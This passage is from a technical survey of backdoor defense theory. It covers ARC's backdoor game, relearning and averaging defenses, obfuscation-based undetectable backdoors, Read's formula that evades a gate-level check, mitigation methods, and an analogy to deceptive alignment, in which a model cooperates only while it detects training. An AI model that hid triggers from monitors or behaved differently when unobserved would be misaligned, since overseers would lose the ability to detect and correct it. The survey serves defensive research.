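*When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) includes a sketch of the proof. It considers every way the class can label all m inputs, including the one with the unknown label, and draws a line between any two labelings that differ on a single input. If the class has VC dimension d, the lines can be turned into arrows so that at most d arrows leave any labeling. The m − 1 known labels fit either one labeling or two. If they fit two, an arrow joins them, and the algorithm predicts the labeling it points to. This prediction is wrong only when the arrow leads away from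 the true labeling, which happens for at most d of the m inputs that could have been the unknown one. Since the inputs are random, each is equally likely to be the unknown one, so the probability of error is at most d/m.

Thresholds can label the inputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 only as 000, 001, 011 or 111. Let the arrows run from left to right along this list, so that at most one leaves each labeling. Suppose the true labeling is 001. If the label of 0.2 is missing, only 001 fits, so the prediction is right. If the label of 0.8 is missing, both 000 and 001 fit, and the arrow points to 001, which is right. If the label of 0.5 is missing, both 001 and 011 fit, and the arrow points to 011, which is wrong. The algorithm errs on one input out of three, which is within the bound.

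Its predictions for different inputs don't have to fit any single function in the class. According to *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026), this lets it avoid limits on learners that must choose one function.

The defender has to decide how many examples to use. More examples improve the prediction but are more likely to include an input whose label the attacker has changed. The table gives the largest possible values of both risks for d = 10 and ε = 0.00001.

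| Examples per prediction | Chance of including a changed label | Error if no label is changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 18% | 0.05% |
| 200,000 | 86% | 0.005% |

Christiano and colleagues set m just above 1/(5ε), which is 20,001 here, so each prediction uses 20,000 examples. The chance that these include a changed label is then at most one in five. That is too high to rely on a single prediction, so the defender repeats the whole procedure r times with new examples and rejects if more than half of the predictions disagree with the received function's label.

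Voting handles changed labels well. Each set of examples is a fresh random draw, so at most about a fifth of the sets will contain a changed label. With r votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the sets contain one is at most e^(−r/200), which is less than 0.005% for 2,000 votes.

Voting is less effective against ordinary prediction errors because all the votes concern the same input, and if that input is hard, most of them may be wrong together. The proof therefore uses a cruder argument based on the average error rate. If a vote is wrong with probability d/m on average, then half or more of the votes are wrong in at most a fraction 2d/m of games, since otherwise the average would be higher. Likewise, a quarter or more are wrong in at most a fraction 4d/m of games.

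If the defender received f, no labels were changed, and they fail with probability at most 2d/m, or 0.1%. If they received g, the majority can be wrong only if a quarter of the votes depend on changed labels or a quarter would be wrong even without them. This happens with probability at most 4d/m + e^(−r/200), which is 0.2% plus the tiny term from the vote. The coin makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most about 3d/m, or 0.15%. Because m is larger than 1/(5ε), this is below 15·d·ε.

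This proof requires a random trigger. The guarantee for each prediction holds for a random input, and it covers the trigger only because the trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one of the few inputs on which the prediction is wrong.

The 0.15% failure rate is for a game in which the coin makes triggers far more common than they would be in practice. The bound allows a thousand false alarms per million ordinary inputs to an untouched function. If real triggers are much rarer than one in a thousand, most of the inputs the defender rejects could be ordinary.

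The defense is also extremely slow. Two thousand votes with 20,000 examples each require 40 million labels, and finding a suitable set of arrows takes exponential time.

### Where the voting method came from

Christiano and colleagues adapted the defense from a result about poisoned training data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) considered an adversary who may replace a fraction η of a learner's training examples to make it mislabel one test input, which is known to the adversary but not to the learner. They proved that if some function in the class fits the original data perfectly, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d·η.

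Their learner divides the training data into blocks, learns from each separately and takes a majority vote. Suppose the adversary can replace 100 examples out of 100,000. The learner makes 700 blocks of about 143 examples, so the replaced examples can affect at most 100 of the 700 votes. Smaller blocks would make each vote less accurate, and larger blocks would be fewer, so the adversary could corrupt a larger share of them. The test input is random here too, and the learner only has to be right for most inputs.

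Christiano and colleagues couldn't apply this theorem directly, because their attacker tampers with the function itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, notes that an attacker who only poisons data never chooses the function directly. But the defender in the game has the advantage of drawing as many fresh examples as they want from the oracle, while Hanneke and colleagues' learner has to divide up a fixed set. Both results contain the same product of VC dimension and tampering rate, which suggests that the game is natural and that its theorem doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the rules.

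Both results leave a wide gap between the constants in their upper and lower bounds, a factor of about 30 for the game. Hanneke and colleagues list closing the gap in their result as an open problem.

### The defense by averaging over nearby functions

An appendix to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* describes a defense that doesn't relearn the function. The defender knows that the function they received is close to f overall, but can't trust it on any particular input, so they look at how similar functions in the class label that input.

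In detail, the defender draws one function h at random from the class and accepts if h agrees with the received function on the given input. The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · distance),

where P is a distribution over the class that the defender fixes beforehand, and the distance is the probability that h and the received function differ on a random input. The larger m is, the closer h tends to be.

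The neighborhood has to be small enough that its members usually agree with f, but large enough that the neighborhoods of f and g are almost the same, so that it hardly matters which function the defender was given. Since f and g are at most ε apart, swapping them changes the probability of drawing any particular h by a factor of at most e^(2mε). The defense therefore fails with probability at most e^(2mε) times the average distance between f and a function drawn from its neighborhood. Raising m reduces the distance but increases the factor. Christiano and colleagues choose m = 1/ε, which makes the factor about 7.4.

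The class in which each function labels a single input 1 and the rest 0 illustrates this. Suppose there are about a million inputs, P gives all the functions equal weight, and ε is two in a million, the distance between any two functions. With m = 1/ε, every other function gets e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the received function's weight. There are about a million other functions, so the defender has less than three chances in a million of drawing the received function itself. If the defender was given g and the trigger, the function it draws, h, almost certainly labels the trigger 0 while g labels it 1, so the defender rejects.

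For a suitable P, the failure probability is at most a constant times d·ε·log(1/(d·ε)), whichever f the attacker chooses. One such P is sampled by drawing m random inputs, choosing at random among the labelings that the class allows, and taking any function that fits. The logarithm makes the bound slightly worse than the one for relearning (the extra factor is about 9 when d is 10 and ε is 0.00001). Christiano and colleagues compare the random draw to learning from examples with a constant fraction of wrong labels, so that some uncertainty always remains. They also proved that this style of argument can't remove the logarithm.

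Even so, Christiano and colleagues consider this defense the more promising one for real backdoors. It takes a single draw instead of many rounds of learning, and someone could approximate the draw for a neural network by adding random noise to its parameters. The defender can also check whether the method is working. If functions drawn from around the received one rarely disagree with it, then functions drawn from around f would be accurate too, up to a modest factor. They hope that a similar method might also detect odd behavior already present in f, which isn't a backdoor under the game's definition, but the theorem covers only the game.

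### Why a rare backdoor looks strange

According to Christiano and colleagues, both defenses work because the attacker must choose a very "strange" function when ε is small compared with 1/d. The defender constructs a similar but more "normal" function and checks whether the two agree on the given input. A backdoored function is strange in that its label for the trigger conflicts with what its other labels suggest. In a simple class, a function's labels constrain one another, so the attacker can't change one without creating such a conflict. A class as flexible as the table of unrelated facts has no such constraints, so the changed label conflicts with nothing.

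Neural networks are closer to the flexible end. ARC notes that their VC dimension is similar to their number of parameters. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 1.5 trillion, and each vote would then need about 300 billion examples. If the backdoor may affect one input in a billion, there is a distribution on which an attacker can reduce any defender to guessing. These figures assume the worst distribution and the worst functions in the class, and ARC calls the standard VC bound for neural networks "notoriously weak". In practice, networks often learn from far fewer examples than the bound requires. The first defense works by learning, so it would improve to the same extent.

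## Backdoor defense when computing time is limited

Defending by relearning takes exponential time, so the theorem about unlimited defenders leaves open whether anyone could run a good defense in practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied defenders who must finish in polynomial time. These defenders can protect every efficiently learnable class of functions, and some classes that aren't efficiently learnable. But if two cryptographic assumptions hold, they can't protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

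### Efficient defendability

Let n be the number of bits in an input. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε smaller than 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detection strategy wins the backdoor game with probability at least 1 − δ. The strategy must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ.

The limit on ε restricts the attacker, whose backdoored function g may differ from the original f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Without this limit, almost no class would qualify. Suppose a class has VC dimension 101 and ε is 0.01. By the theorem for unlimited defenders, some attack succeeds at least ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 50% of the time, so no defender can do better than guessing. A defender who wants to win 99% of games needs ε to be at most 0.0002.

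A polynomially small ε is also enough for a defender with unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues assume that every function in the class has a description of polynomial length. If the descriptions are R bits long, the class contains at most 2^R functions, so its VC dimension is at most R. Relearning then fails with probability at most 15·R·ε, which is less than δ when ε is below δ/(15R). An unlimited defender can protect every class that the definition covers, so computing time is the only obstacle when a class is not efficiently defendable.

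### Learning as a defense

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender relearns the function and takes a vote as before, but uses the efficient learner in place of the exponential-time prediction algorithm.

To reach 99% confidence, the proof sets the learner's error rate and its failure probability to 1/1,200 each and uses 922 votes. Ordinary prediction errors add at most 0.5 percentage points to the defender's failure rate, and examples with changed labels add slightly less than 0.5.

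The more examples the learner needs, the smaller ε has to be. For the threshold functions described earlier, a learner needs about 8,500 examples to reach that accuracy. The chance that a set of examples includes a changed label must be at most one in five, so ε can be at most about 1 in 42,500. Other classes need more examples and a smaller ε, but an efficient learner never needs more than a polynomial number.

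### Defense without learning

Christiano and colleagues showed that the converse is false in the random-oracle model, where everyone can query a perfectly random function. In their example, each function has an n-bit key K and labels an input x with the oracle's one-bit answer to K followed by x. Each function therefore behaves like its own table of 2^n random bits.

Any two of these tables disagree on about half of their entries. With 20-bit inputs there are about a million tables, each with about a million entries, and even the most similar pair should disagree on roughly 520,000 of them. The attacker can't find a g that almost matches f, so the defender wins by accepting everything. If the attacker chose a distribution that puts nearly all the probability on a few inputs, the trigger would usually be one of those inputs, and changing its label would exceed the limit on ε.

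Learning these functions is much harder. The labels a learner has seen don't help it predict the others unless it can identify the key, and there are 2^n keys to try.

This example is a little unsatisfying because the attacker has no valid move. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a special case to each function, whose description now includes one input z and its label. The attacker can then always create a backdoor by making z the trigger. The defender reads the description and rejects if their input is z, which happens by accident only once in 2^n games. Defense is still easy and learning is still not efficient, though Christiano and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived".

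A fixed table of coin tosses could replace the random oracle, but storing it would take exponential space. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table, which would give a counterexample that computers could evaluate. This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, because cryptographers build pseudorandom functions from them. But a pseudorandom function only has to look random when someone picks the key at random, and the attacker picks keys deliberately. Two keys might produce nearly identical functions. For example, a pseudorandom function with the special case above added would still look random, because an efficient observer would almost never query z. The defender can read z from the description in that class, but the similarity between two functions might be harder to notice in another.

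### How obfuscation defeats the defender

A Boolean circuit computes its output by passing the input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist.

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. Its security is also defined by a game, which *On the Cryptographic Futility of Non-Collapsing Measurements* (2025) describes for circuits that may query an oracle. The adversary submits two circuits, and the game stops if their outputs differ on any input. Otherwise, the challenger obfuscates one of them and the adversary tries to tell which. The usual definition, as in *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026),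 also requires the circuits to be the same size. For example, (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 always give the same result. If someone pads the smaller circuit with useless gates until the sizes match and then obfuscates one of the two, no efficient adversary should be able to tell which formula it came from.

The attack also uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The holder of its key K can produce a punctured key, which computes the function everywhere except at one chosen input. The missing value looks like a uniformly random bit to anyone who has only the punctured key.

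A construction published by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali in 1986 makes this possible. It uses a generator that turns one random-looking seed into a left seed and a right seed. The function starts from K, each bit of the input selects the left or right seed, and the last seed determines the output. To puncture a function of three-bit inputs at 101, the holder of K gives out the seeds reached by 0, 11 and 100. Anyone can compute the other seven outputs from these three seeds, but not the seed for 101.

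The attacker proceeds as follows.

1. They choose the uniform distribution and a random key K. The original function f is an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K and outputs one bit.
2. When they see the trigger t, they puncture K at t.
3. They write a circuit that uses the punctured key on every input except t. For t, it returns a stored bit, the opposite of f(t). The obfuscated version of this circuit is g.

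Since g differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs, it is valid even when ε is 2⁻ⁿ. The defender has to tell whether it was given f and a random input or g and the trigger. The proof connects these two cases through two intermediate ones.

| Pair | Circuit before obfuscation | Input |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full key K | Random x |
| B | Full key K | t |
| C | Punctured key, with the correct bit stored for t | t |
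| D | Punctured key, with the opposite bit stored for t | t |

Pairs A and B have exactly the same distribution, because f doesn't depend on t and t is itself a random input.

The circuits in B and C compute the same function, but one uses the full key and the other uses the punctured key with the missing value filled in. An efficient defender that could tell their obfuscated versions apart would break the obfuscator.

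C and D differ only in the stored bit. If a defender accepted C noticeably more often than D, someone with only the punctured key could test whether a given bit is the true value at t or a coin toss. They would store the bit in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and give the result to the defender along with t. This test is efficient only because the obfuscator is. The defender's decision would be evidence about the bit, which contradicts the security of the punctured key.

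Suppose an efficient defender accepts A two percentage points more often than D. The defender accepts A and B at the same rate, so the rate must fall by at least one point between B and C or between C and D. Either drop would break one of the two assumptions, so an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing.

Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument, because the intermediate cases combine features of the first and last cases. Goldwasser and Micali's proof for longer messages, which changed one message into another one bit at a time, has the same structure.

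A defender with unlimited computing time would beat this attack almost every time. If the inputs have 100 bits and the circuits take a million bits to describe, relearning fails at most about once in 10²³ games. A defender with limited time also has all the information needed to find the trigger, but can't find it in a reasonable time.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Under this theorem, the defender would benefit from breaking a cryptographic scheme, whereas in cryptography the attacker usually does. A successful attack on iO would mean the theorem no longer shows that defense is infeasible, but it would not by itself provide a defense.

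The assumption that iO exists is much stronger than the assumption that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers first hoped for obfuscated programs that reveal nothing except their outputs, but a 2001 result showed that this is impossible in general. As *Obfuscation* (2026) explains, having a program's code always gives people something that querying it doesn't, such as the ability to run the program on its own code. Researchers then turned to iO, and many attempts to build it failed. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed it from well-studied assumptions. One of these concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could break it.

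Other proposed constructions, intended to resist quantum computers, use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* mentions one from 2025 that relies on NTRU, a problem about lattices with extra algebraic structure, and on a new problem called Equivocal LWE.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attacks for ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Attacking the current US standards with the new algorithm would take far more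 than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even for the smallest keys.

The algorithm could still matter for the theory of iO, which depends on how attacks scale. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists an NTRU-based signature standard among the systems whose security analysis could be affected. The speedup applies to one kind of algebraic structure, extremely large power-of-two cyclotomic rings. If the NTRU-based obfuscator uses such rings, the claim that it resists quantum computers needs to be re-examined. Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction does not use structured lattices, so the algorithm does not affect it.

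A month earlier, an OpenAI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. This doesn't rule out one-way functions, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow to count as efficient. The refutation also has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

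The impossibility result therefore still holds for defenders with ordinary computers. It is less certain for defenders with quantum computers, because they could break the best-supported construction of iO.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

The obfuscated circuit is an extreme case. For simpler functions, the defender may be able to detect a trigger by looking at how the function computes its output. Christiano and colleagues prove this for decision trees, which read one input bit at a time and branch on its value until they reach a leaf holding a label. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree reads on the way to it.

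The defender rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf. This works because a tree can treat a rare input differently only after many tests, and if the tree has few leaves, random inputs seldom reach the deep ones. The result requires all inputs to be equally likely, so that a random input reaches a given leaf of depth k with probability 2^(−k).

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2⁻⁴¹ (about one in 2.2 trillion), and the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf deeper than 20.

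A defender given f and a random input fails only if the input reaches one of these deep leaves. There are at most 1,000 deep leaves, and each receives at most 2⁻²¹ of all inputs, so the failure probability is at most 1,000/2²¹, or about 1 in 2,097.

Suppose the defender received g and the trigger t. Let a be the depth of the leaf that t reaches in f, and b the depth of the leaf it reaches in g. Consider all inputs that match t on every bit tested along either path. They reach the same leaves as t, so f and g disagree on all of them. At most a + b bits are fixed, so these inputs make up at least 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. A valid backdoor can change f's output on at most 2⁻⁴¹ of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 41. Since t is random, a is greater than 20 with probability at most 1 in 2,097. Otherwise, a is at most 20, so b is at least 21 and the defender correctly rejects.

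The defender therefore fails less than once in 2,000 games, whichever function they receive. They run one tree on one input and need no other examples.

Relearning would be more accurate but take far more computation. With 100-bit inputs, counting the possible trees shows that their VC dimension is at most about 10,000. The general theorem then guarantees fewer than one failure in 10 million games, but each vote would need about 440 billion examples. The depth check also depends heavily on the uniform distribution. If an attacker could make most inputs reach one deep leaf, the defender would reject nearly everything.

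Decision trees were already efficiently defendable when inputs are uniform. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns them from random examples, but one exists for learners that can choose which inputs to have labeled. A defender can use it because they have the whole tree and can label any input. The depth check is faster, since such algorithms generally need at least as many labeled examples as the input has bits.

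### Mechanistic defenses and Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call the depth check "mechanistic" because it uses the way the tree computes its output, while relearning uses only the function's outputs on samples. They give this description and an example, but no exact definition for telling whether a given defense is mechanistic.

An obvious way to extend the idea to Boolean formulas is to look at each gate. The defender notes which pair of bits the gate receives on the given input and calculates how often a random input would produce that pair. If any gate receives a very rare pair, the defender rejects the input.

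Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four input bits, the original function is x₄ AND x₃, and the backdoored one is

((x₁ OR x₄x₂)x₂ OR x₄x₃)x₃,

where two terms written side by side are joined by AND. Multiplied out, this is x₁x₂x₃ OR x₄x₃. It differs from the original only on the input 1110, which is the trigger. The table follows the trigger through the formula.

| Gate | Bits it receives on the trigger | Share of random inputs with the same bits |
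|---|---|---|
| x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁ OR the result | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| That result AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| OR of the last two results | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| That result AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

No gate receives an unusual pair of bits. The same pattern continues for any number of bits, with a single input as the trigger. With 21 bits, the trigger is one of about two million inputs, yet every gate still receives each possible pair of bits on at least one-eighth of all inputs.

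The formula hides the trigger because its intermediate values can be 1 for two reasons. On the trigger, the 1 comes from x₁ and remains at each step because all the bits up to x₂₀ are 1. On ordinary inputs, x₂₁ can introduce a new 1 at every step, so intermediate 1s are common and don't reveal their source. Multiplying out the formula separates the two sources. The product x₁x₂…x₂₀ equals 1 on the trigger but on only about one in a million random inputs, and the gate check would catch it.

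Read's example therefore rules out one simple check, but a defense that rewrites the formula first might still work. The defender would need an efficient way to rewrite any formula into a form that reveals any hidden trigger. For general circuits, no efficient method can always do this if iO exists, because it would expose the trigger that iO had hidden.

### Between trees and circuits

Christiano and colleagues consider it a central challenge to find a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They suggest circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest path from input to output grows with the logarithm of n. Boolean formulas of polynomial size can compute the same functions.

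*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, covers the evidence that this class is hard to learn. The evidence rests on the assumption that it is hard to find cube roots modulo N, a product of two secret primes. For example, if N is 55, the cube root of 13 is 7, because 7 cubed is 343, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 55. Anyone can produce such examples by choosing a number and cubing it. Someone who could efficiently learn from them the rule that leads from 13 back to 7 could find cube roots without knowing the primes. Log-depth circuits can compute this rule when the inputs are in a suitable form, so an efficient learner for these circuits would break the assumption.

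It is unclear whether an efficient defender could protect the same class. The proof for polynomial-size circuits would apply to this class only if the obfuscated functions fit into circuits this shallow. If an efficient defender could protect the class, Christiano and colleagues would have their natural example, but the defense would probably have to be new, since the defender couldn't rely on learning. If it couldn't, then detecting a backdoor can be infeasible even in quite simple circuits.

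This question and the conjecture about pseudorandom functions both appear to remain open as of December 2026. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't settle either of them.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only while it detects training. In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a fully cooperative model, g is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input on which g stops cooperating. The attacker corresponds to the training process, though nobody needs to have planned the deception. ARC sees a tension in deciding how to restrict the adversary, because an unrestricted adversary always wins but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

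The result for unlimited defenders initially seems encouraging for alignment. An unlimited defender wins when ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. ARC argues that ε is probably this small for a deceptive model, because training would correct a model that misbehaved often enough. For example, a model that misbehaves on one input in a billion would do so about twenty times in twenty billion training examples. The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

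However, the game requires a random trigger, and real training has no equivalent rule. A deceptive model would stop cooperating because of its own reasoning about whether it was still in training. Relearning works in the game because the new function usually gives the trigger the same label as the original function without the backdoor. In real training, a newly trained model could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first and stop cooperating on the same inputs, in which case the vote would show no disagreement. ARC concludes that this defense seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy. It has a similar concern about other methods that favor more "normal" functions, because deceptive reasoning might be general and simple enough for these methods to favor it too.

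Mechanistic defenses may avoid this problem. Christiano and colleagues hope to detect the part of the computation that determines that training is over, which would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. Such a defense would not depend on a newly trained model being honest. This seems the most promising way to apply the game's results to alignment, but there is little evidence for it. Decision trees are the only natural class for which they have a proven mechanistic defense, and Read's formula is an example of a short formula in which an active mechanism looks ordinary at every gate.

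The result about obfuscation also applies only loosely, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. Kaneko gives a reason to doubt that one common kind of attack could produce one either. If an attacker can install a hidden trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples, then training has in effect learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labeled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs could learn it the same way.

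Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule improved together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender in this argument already has examples of triggers, and someone defending against deceptive alignment may have none.

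ARC still treats the theorem as a warning because trained networks are hard to understand even without deliberate obfuscation. As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the defender information about how the function was made. In the obfuscation attack, a defender who knew the full key K could compute the original label of t and compare it with the label from the function they received. Developers have no such key for a neural network, but they can observe the whole training process, including the data. ARC later developed this idea into a plan for monitoring training.

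ARC also suggests several ways to change the game. A learner could produce the original function from a dataset. The attacker could choose the trigger, as long as it satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The rules could limit the attacker's computation, or let the defender see a record of it.

This record would be the closest counterpart to observing training, but an exact version of the game would have to specify what the record contains. If it included f, the game would be trivial. In real training, f is a cooperative model that nobody has built, so the record could show only how g developed.

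## Other definitions of backdoor security and how they compare

ARC's game is one of several recent attempts to define backdoor security. In some of the others, the attacker chooses the trigger, or the defender must judge a whole model without seeing a trigger. In another, the defender doesn't look for a backdoor at all. These choices determine which theorems can be proved, so a defense that works under one definition may fail under another.

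### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, contains the earlier result that led ARC to show its defender a particular input. Goldwasser helped define secure encryption in the 1980s, and the paper's definition of an undetectable backdoor has much in common with the two-message game.

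*Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Vaikuntanathan, explains the definition with the example of a bank that pays a startup to train a model for loan decisions. The startup secretly uses a dishonest training algorithm, which outputs a backdoor key along with the model. A second algorithm takes the key and any customer's record x, and finds a record x′ within distance β of x for which the model makes the opposite decision.

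The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient algorithm has at most a negligible advantage in telling the startup's model from an honestly trained one. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only query the model. In the white-box version, it also receives the model's weights and the training data. Choi and Wu list another property an attacker would want, non-replicability, which means that nobody without the key can efficiently find inputs like x′.

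The main theorem is that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor. The attacker needs to change at most n^c of an input's n coordinates, where c can be any positive constant. With a million coordinates and c = 1/3, that is 100. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it is enough to assume that one-way functions exist. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir also proved white-box undetectability for random Fourier features, a method that fits a simple classifier to randomly chosen features of the input. That result assumes a certain problem related to lattices is hard.

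Honest models have a milder version of the same weakness. Choi and Wu point out that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of random n-bit inputs, almost any input can be turned into one it gets wrong by flipping at most a constant times √n bits. A backdoor needs far fewer changes and works on every input.

This theorem doesn't contradict ARC's results for learnable classes, because the bank has to judge a model, while ARC's defender has to judge an input. Even if the bank received an altered record x′, ARC's theorems wouldn't show that the bank could recognize it, because they cover only triggers drawn at random, and the startup computed x′ deliberately.

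### Repairing answers without finding the backdoor

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

One older method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and returns the label that the model gives most often. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, includes a theorem about how far this protection extends. If the noise has standard deviation σ and 84% of the noisy copies get the same label, the smoothed model gives that label to every input within a distance of about σ. If 98% do, the distance is about 2σ. However, an attacker who wants a wrong answer on one input can make the model mislabel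 the whole region around it, so that most of the noisy copies get the wrong label too. The region can be so small that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at points across the whole input range. The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 9, and has the calculator work out 17 + 9 = 26, then 25 − 9 = 16, then 26 + 16 = 42. Each step is a random question with a 15% chance of error, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works even if the calculator always gets 17 + 25 wrong.

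A mitigator is a defender who does something similar for a machine-learning model. It can query the suspect model and may also use random examples from the real population. A global mitigator outputs a complete clean model, while a local mitigator takes one input and outputs a label for it.

The definition of security requires the mitigator's output to be nearly independent of which accurate model the attacker supplied. As Alam and Saalmann put it, there must be a simulator that never uses the suspect model and whose answers have almost the same distribution as the mitigator's. This must hold for every input and every suspect model that is accurate enough on average. The definition therefore covers both a backdoor that favors a secret list of customers and one that lets a key reverse any decision. The mitigator must also be accurate and take much less work than training a new model, since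 otherwise the defender could train one instead.

The repaired answer can still be wrong, as an honest model's answer can. The definition only ensures that the attacker has almost no control over where the mistakes are.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a local mitigator for tasks in which the correct label is close to a linear function of n numbers and the inputs are uniform over a convex region, such as a ball. To label an input, the mitigator picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it. Each point on its own is uniform over the region, so the suspect model is probably accurate there. The mitigator extrapolates linearly from the model's labels at the two points to the input, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the results. An attacker who corrupts the model's labels near the input gains almost nothing, because the mitigator rarely queries the model there.

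This method needs no clean examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, small errors grow. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, nearly all the volume is close to the surface, so to label the center, the mitigator might have to use points at distances of 0.98 and 0.99 from it. If the two labels are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the line extended through them is off by almost 0.2 at the center. A second version reduces this growth and removes any systematic bias, but it needs clean examples and assumes that the noise in the correct labels is not malicious.

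Their global mitigator works for functions made of a few parities with large weights. A parity is a product of some of the input bits, and if bits are written as 1 and −1, any function of them is a weighted sum of parities. The AND of two bits, for example, uses four parities with weights of ½ or −½, and every other parity has weight 0. If an attacker changes the output on one input in a thousand, no weight moves by more than 0.002, so the defender can still find the four important parities by querying the suspect model. The defender can then estimate their weights again from clean examples, which keeps the changed outputs from affecting the result.

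For some classes of functions, global mitigation is easier than learning. The global mitigator runs in polynomial time if every parity in a function involves at most log₂ n of the n bits and the suspect model is wrong on at most a fraction of inputs proportional to 1/n². Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples alone.

All these guarantees depend on the structure of the task. The defender can check the suspect model's average accuracy with a modest number of random examples, but generally has to assume that the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a combination of a few strong parities. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. Until that is answered, we have no reason to expect these methods to repair a chatbot.

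### A watermark, a defense or a transferable attack

A model's owner can also use a backdoor as a watermark, planting unusual behavior in the model and later testing for it to recognize a stolen copy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that every learning task allows at least one of a watermark of this kind, a defense against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack.

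Two players, Alice and Bob, share a task with an allowed error rate ε, say 1%.

- In a watermark, Alice trains an accurate model, gives it to Bob and sends him a set of questions. Bob can't tell them from ordinary ones, and gets more than 2% wrong even if he tries to remove the watermark. Someone who trained their own model with Alice's resources could get at most 2% wrong.
- In a defense, Bob trains an accurate model and shows it to Alice, who sends him questions. Either his model gets at most 7% of them wrong, or he notices that they are an attack. He must not raise the alarm over ordinary questions.
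- In a transferable attack, Alice sends questions that look ordinary, and Bob gets more than 2% wrong whatever model he trains with the same resources as hers.

The theorem measures resources by the size of the circuit a player can use. Let S be the size needed to learn the task. Then at least one of the following exists: a watermark that Alice can make with a circuit of size S and Bob can't remove with one smaller than about √S; a defense that Bob can run with a circuit of size proportional to S and that works against attackers smaller than about √S; or a transferable attack when both players have circuits of size S. Głuch and colleagues draw the rule of thumb that if an attacker can run T steps of computation, a defender should plan for about T².

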